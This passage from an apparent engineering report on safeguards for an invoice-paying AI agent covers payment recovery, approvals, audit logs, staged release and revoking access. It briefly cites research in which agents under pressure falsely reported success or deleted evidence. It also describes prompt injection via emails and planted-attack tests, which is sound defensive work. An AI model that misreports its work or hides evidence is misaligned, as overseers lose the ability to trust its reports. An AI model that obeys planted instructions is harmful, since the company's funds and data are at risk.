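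1. Before paying, the harness saves the key and the remaining steps in storage that survives a crash. After the bank's confirmation it marks the invoice "paid, not in ledger", and the payment rule counts it as paid.
2. If the ledger recognises keys and this one is still valid, the harness repeats the ledger request with the same key.
3. Otherwise it asks the ledger whether the entry exists. If it does, the work is done.
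4. If it doesn't, the harness waits. The ledger may still be processing the earlier request, so the harness may send another only after the ledger's guaranteed maximum processing time, and only if the entry is still missing.
5. If the ledger guarantees no such time, or rejects the entry, the accounts staff get the case along with the bank's confirmation.

Engineers should write the steps for recovering from these failures as code rather than leave them to the model. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated such failures. A planning program that looked several steps ahead completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did each of three simpler procedures. In a separate test, two locally run models completed nine of 58 cases when they chose the next step from the evidence, and 30 when the planner recommended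 one. A safety check screened every proposal, so the additional failures were unfinished tasks rather than harmful actions. The two tests used different cases, and larger models might do better, but if simple procedures do as well as elaborate planning, there is little reason to use a language model to choose recovery steps.

Engineers can make a lost reply easier to spot by having the agent write "payment pending" in the ledger before it sends the money. If the reply is then lost, the pending entry stays in the ledger, where accountants will look for it.

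No harness can guarantee on its own that a payment is made only once. *Agent libOS* cites a proof that one workflow system recovers from crashes exactly as if they had never happened, but the part about storage leaves out calls to outside services, because repeating them can have visible duplicate effects. The guarantee depends on what the bank and the ledger offer, and engineers often can't tell this from the connector. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol. Many carry the protocol's standard labels, but the labels can't fully express any of the features that would rule out these mistakes. The engineers have to read the provider's documentation or choose another provider.

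### Undoing a step

When a later failure means that an earlier step should not stand, a compensating action repairs the effect of that step without erasing it. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

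The agent could have avoided the loss by adding up the prices first. *Cordon* (2026) makes this a rule by having software hold back all outside effects until it has checked the whole set, and then release them together. After release, the software can only compensate for the effects. For the invoice agent, this means matching the invoice, checking the account and getting any necessary approval before paying.

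*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for having a language model find the compensating action and its inputs, because the model can invent either. Engineers can instead pair each action with its compensation in advance.

Sources disagree about whether an agent needs separate permission to undo an action, which is called compensation. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that allows an action also allows its compensation if the reason for the action no longer holds. *Agent libOS* would require separate permission. That seems safer when money is involved, because an attacker who can trigger cancellations can stop a supplier's payments, but it is hardly necessary for deleting a draft letter.

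There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

The harness also needs limits on each run, and Steinder and Franke list four: text processed, tool calls, time and money. A limit that stopped the run between the payment and the ledger entry would cause the failure described above. Reaching a limit should therefore stop the model from starting new work, while ordinary code finishes any payment already under way.

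### When a person should approve

An approval step, like any other component, can handle only a limited number of requests and will get some of them wrong. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. A payment rule in software can do this check for routine invoices. A person should decide on new commitments, payments above $5,000 and the first payment to a changed bank account, though the exact list is a matter of judgement.

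Pan and Hou require approval for 20 of their 85 tools, and their software raises the risk level of any action that affects more than ten records or cannot be undone. They count 23 needless escalations in 1,247 calls, or under 2%. The share of escalations that were needless matters more to the person receiving them. If the average escalation rate of 18.3% applies to those calls, about 228 were escalated, and about one in ten of those was needless.

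Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against exempting messages sent inside the company, because a hijacked assistant could email an employee and ask them to approve something dangerous.

OpenAI says that approvers should see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, and not just the name of a familiar service. A request from the invoice agent might look like this:

```
Pay        $6,210 to Harlow Paper, account ending 207
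Account    changed 3 days ago
Order      PO-4502, 135 boxes at $46, none received
Reason     amount is over $5,000
```

The second and third lines give the manager good reasons to refuse. Software should take those lines from company records, not from the agent's explanation. The approval should also cover exactly this request. Pan and Hou's system saves the complete request, lets the agent carry on with other work, and runs the saved version once somebody approves it.

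Engineers often warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them. The evidence that this happens with agents is weak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their warning with a 2008 paper on mental fatigue and a 2017 study of privacy notices in apps, neither of which involved people approving an agent's actions. The effect is plausible, but these studies don't establish how many requests a day are too many.

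*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of Zafin's own system, provides a little evidence on the human workload. It reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request (median two) for work on two of the company's codebases. These included steering and correcting the system as well as approving its work.

The case for more approvals is that a person can notice problems no rule covers, such as a delivery that never came or an implausible explanation. Approval also means that someone has taken responsibility for each payment. Reading every invoice isn't prohibitively expensive either, since 50,000 invoices a year at two minutes each take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job.

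Reviewing the agent's work is much of what the company bought the agent to avoid, and the approver may do it badly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices would lead to a wrong payment. A manager who reads all 1,000 might grow careless and catch 30% of the 20, or six. A manager who reads only the 100 riskiest might catch 90% of the wrong ones among them. That is about 11 if the 100 include 12 of the 20. If they include only five, it is four or five, fewer than the manager would catch by reading everything.

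Requiring fewer approvals is therefore safer only if the company can identify enough of the risky payments, which in this example means at least seven of the 20. Staff can check this by reviewing a random sample of the payments that went through without approval. The company can also measure how well its approvers perform by occasionally sending them a test request they should refuse. Both suggestions are this report's judgement, but they would replace guesses about approver fatigue with the company's own figures.

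### Logs that connect a person to an effect

When a payment turns out to be wrong, the company needs to know who asked for the work, which agent did it and what changed. OpenAI lists the minimum that a log should hold. For the Harlow payment, a record might be:

```
person     M. Ortiz, accounts clerk
agent      invoice agent, version 14
task       T-88213, process today's invoices
context    email 5521 (reference only), payment rule version 9
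action     pay_invoice HARLOW-20931, $1,840, account ending 207
decision   allowed by rule, no approval needed
effect     bank reference 77-104-9, ledger entry 30417
```

The last two lines let investigators tell an attempt that a rule blocked from a payment that went through. The log stores a reference to the email rather than its text, because a log full of customers' messages would itself be a target for attackers.

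Steinder and Franke add that the agent must not be able to change the log. They cite research in which agents under pressure falsely reported success or deleted evidence. They also note that a mistake can surface long after it happens, as when an outdated note read at step 3 causes a failure at step 18. *Always-On Agents* therefore recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If someone discovers that Harlow's account number has been false since 2 October, one search finds every payment that used it.

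### Tests with planted attacks

OpenAI recommends hiding malicious instructions in otherwise useful test material and tracing each one to the system it was meant to affect. For the invoice agent, testers can put a false instruction in a realistic invoice, then check both the form the model fills in and the payment system's response.

But if the model ignores the instruction, the test doesn't check the payment rule. Testers should also send the forbidden request straight to the payment system to simulate a hijacked model. They can test recovery by making the ledger drop its reply after a payment.

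Benthall and Clark recommend testing critical values separately where they enter and leave the system, as well as testing the whole task. For example, a whole-task test may show only that an invoice went to staff unnecessarily, while a test of the extracted total shows that the model read $1,840 as $1,480.

A provider can change its model, so the company should keep using the same version where the provider allows this, and repeat the tests before moving to a new one. Daunis's system can run two versions of a workflow side by side and compare the results. If the workflow makes payments, only one version may have access to the bank, and the other should record what it would have done.

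### Releasing the agent in stages

OpenAI advises companies to start with a narrow purpose and extend it as evidence builds up. It gives no thresholds. One possible sequence for the invoice agent is:

1. The agent proposes payments, the staff pay as before, and somebody compares the two.
2. The agent pays invoices under $500 from ten well-known suppliers.
3. The agent pays any matching invoice up to $5,000.

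Simple arithmetic can help set the steps. After a trial on 300 random invoices without error, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 invoices could result in ten wrong payments, which would cost at most $5,000 at the second stage but up to $50,000 at the third. The company may want the agent to process several thousand invoices without error before it raises the limit. It also needs to test separately for attacks at every stage.

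### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

OpenAI emphasises that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. If staff only stop the agent, a credential it has already passed to another service may still work, and if they only revoke the credential, work already under way continues. The staff on duty need to be able to do both without waiting for the engineer who built the agent.

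Neither operation brings back money. The company also has to cancel payments the bank has scheduled but not sent, and check the saved list of unfinished invoices for any marked "paid, not in ledger". OpenAI recommends removing the narrowest risky capability, so a company might switch off payments but let the agent keep sorting mail. If outsiders may have taken over the agent, it is safer to switch everything off until somebody has read the logs.

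OpenAI also advises companies to write down who responds and what must be true before the agent restarts, and to practise the response before they give an agent broad autonomy. This advice comes from a vendor and isn't supported by measurements, but a drill takes little effort and may reveal that the only person authorised to revoke the credential is unavailable.

### From each failure to its barrier

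| Failure | Barrier | What the barrier guarantees | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains planted instructions | A model without tools reads it and fills in a fixed form | The email can't choose a tool or a bank account | False entries about the sender's own invoice |
| The agent requests too large a payment | The payment rule checks the order | No order is overpaid, if its record is right | Payment for goods that never arrived |
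| Confidential prices leave by email | Standard letters and a list of permitted network addresses | No text written by the model reaches a supplier | Leaks through a compromised connector or the model's provider |
| The agent pays twice after a lost reply | A key that the payment system recognises | One payment per key while the key is valid | Expired keys, and the same bill under a new number |
| The payment succeeds and the ledger entry fails | A saved record of unfinished steps | The harness knows that it has paid, even after a crash | Cases that only the staff can settle |
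| The agent tries to renew a subscription | A manager's approval | No payment without a decision, if the order system marks contracts correctly | A manager who approves without reading |
| The agent repeats steps endlessly | Limits on text, calls, time and money | A maximum cost per run | Invoices left in the queue |
| A new model version behaves differently | Repeated tests and staged release | Nothing certain, only an estimated failure rate | Rare failures and new attacks |
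| An attacker controls the agent | Stopping it and revoking its access | No new payments once every credential has ended | Money already sent and data already disclosed |
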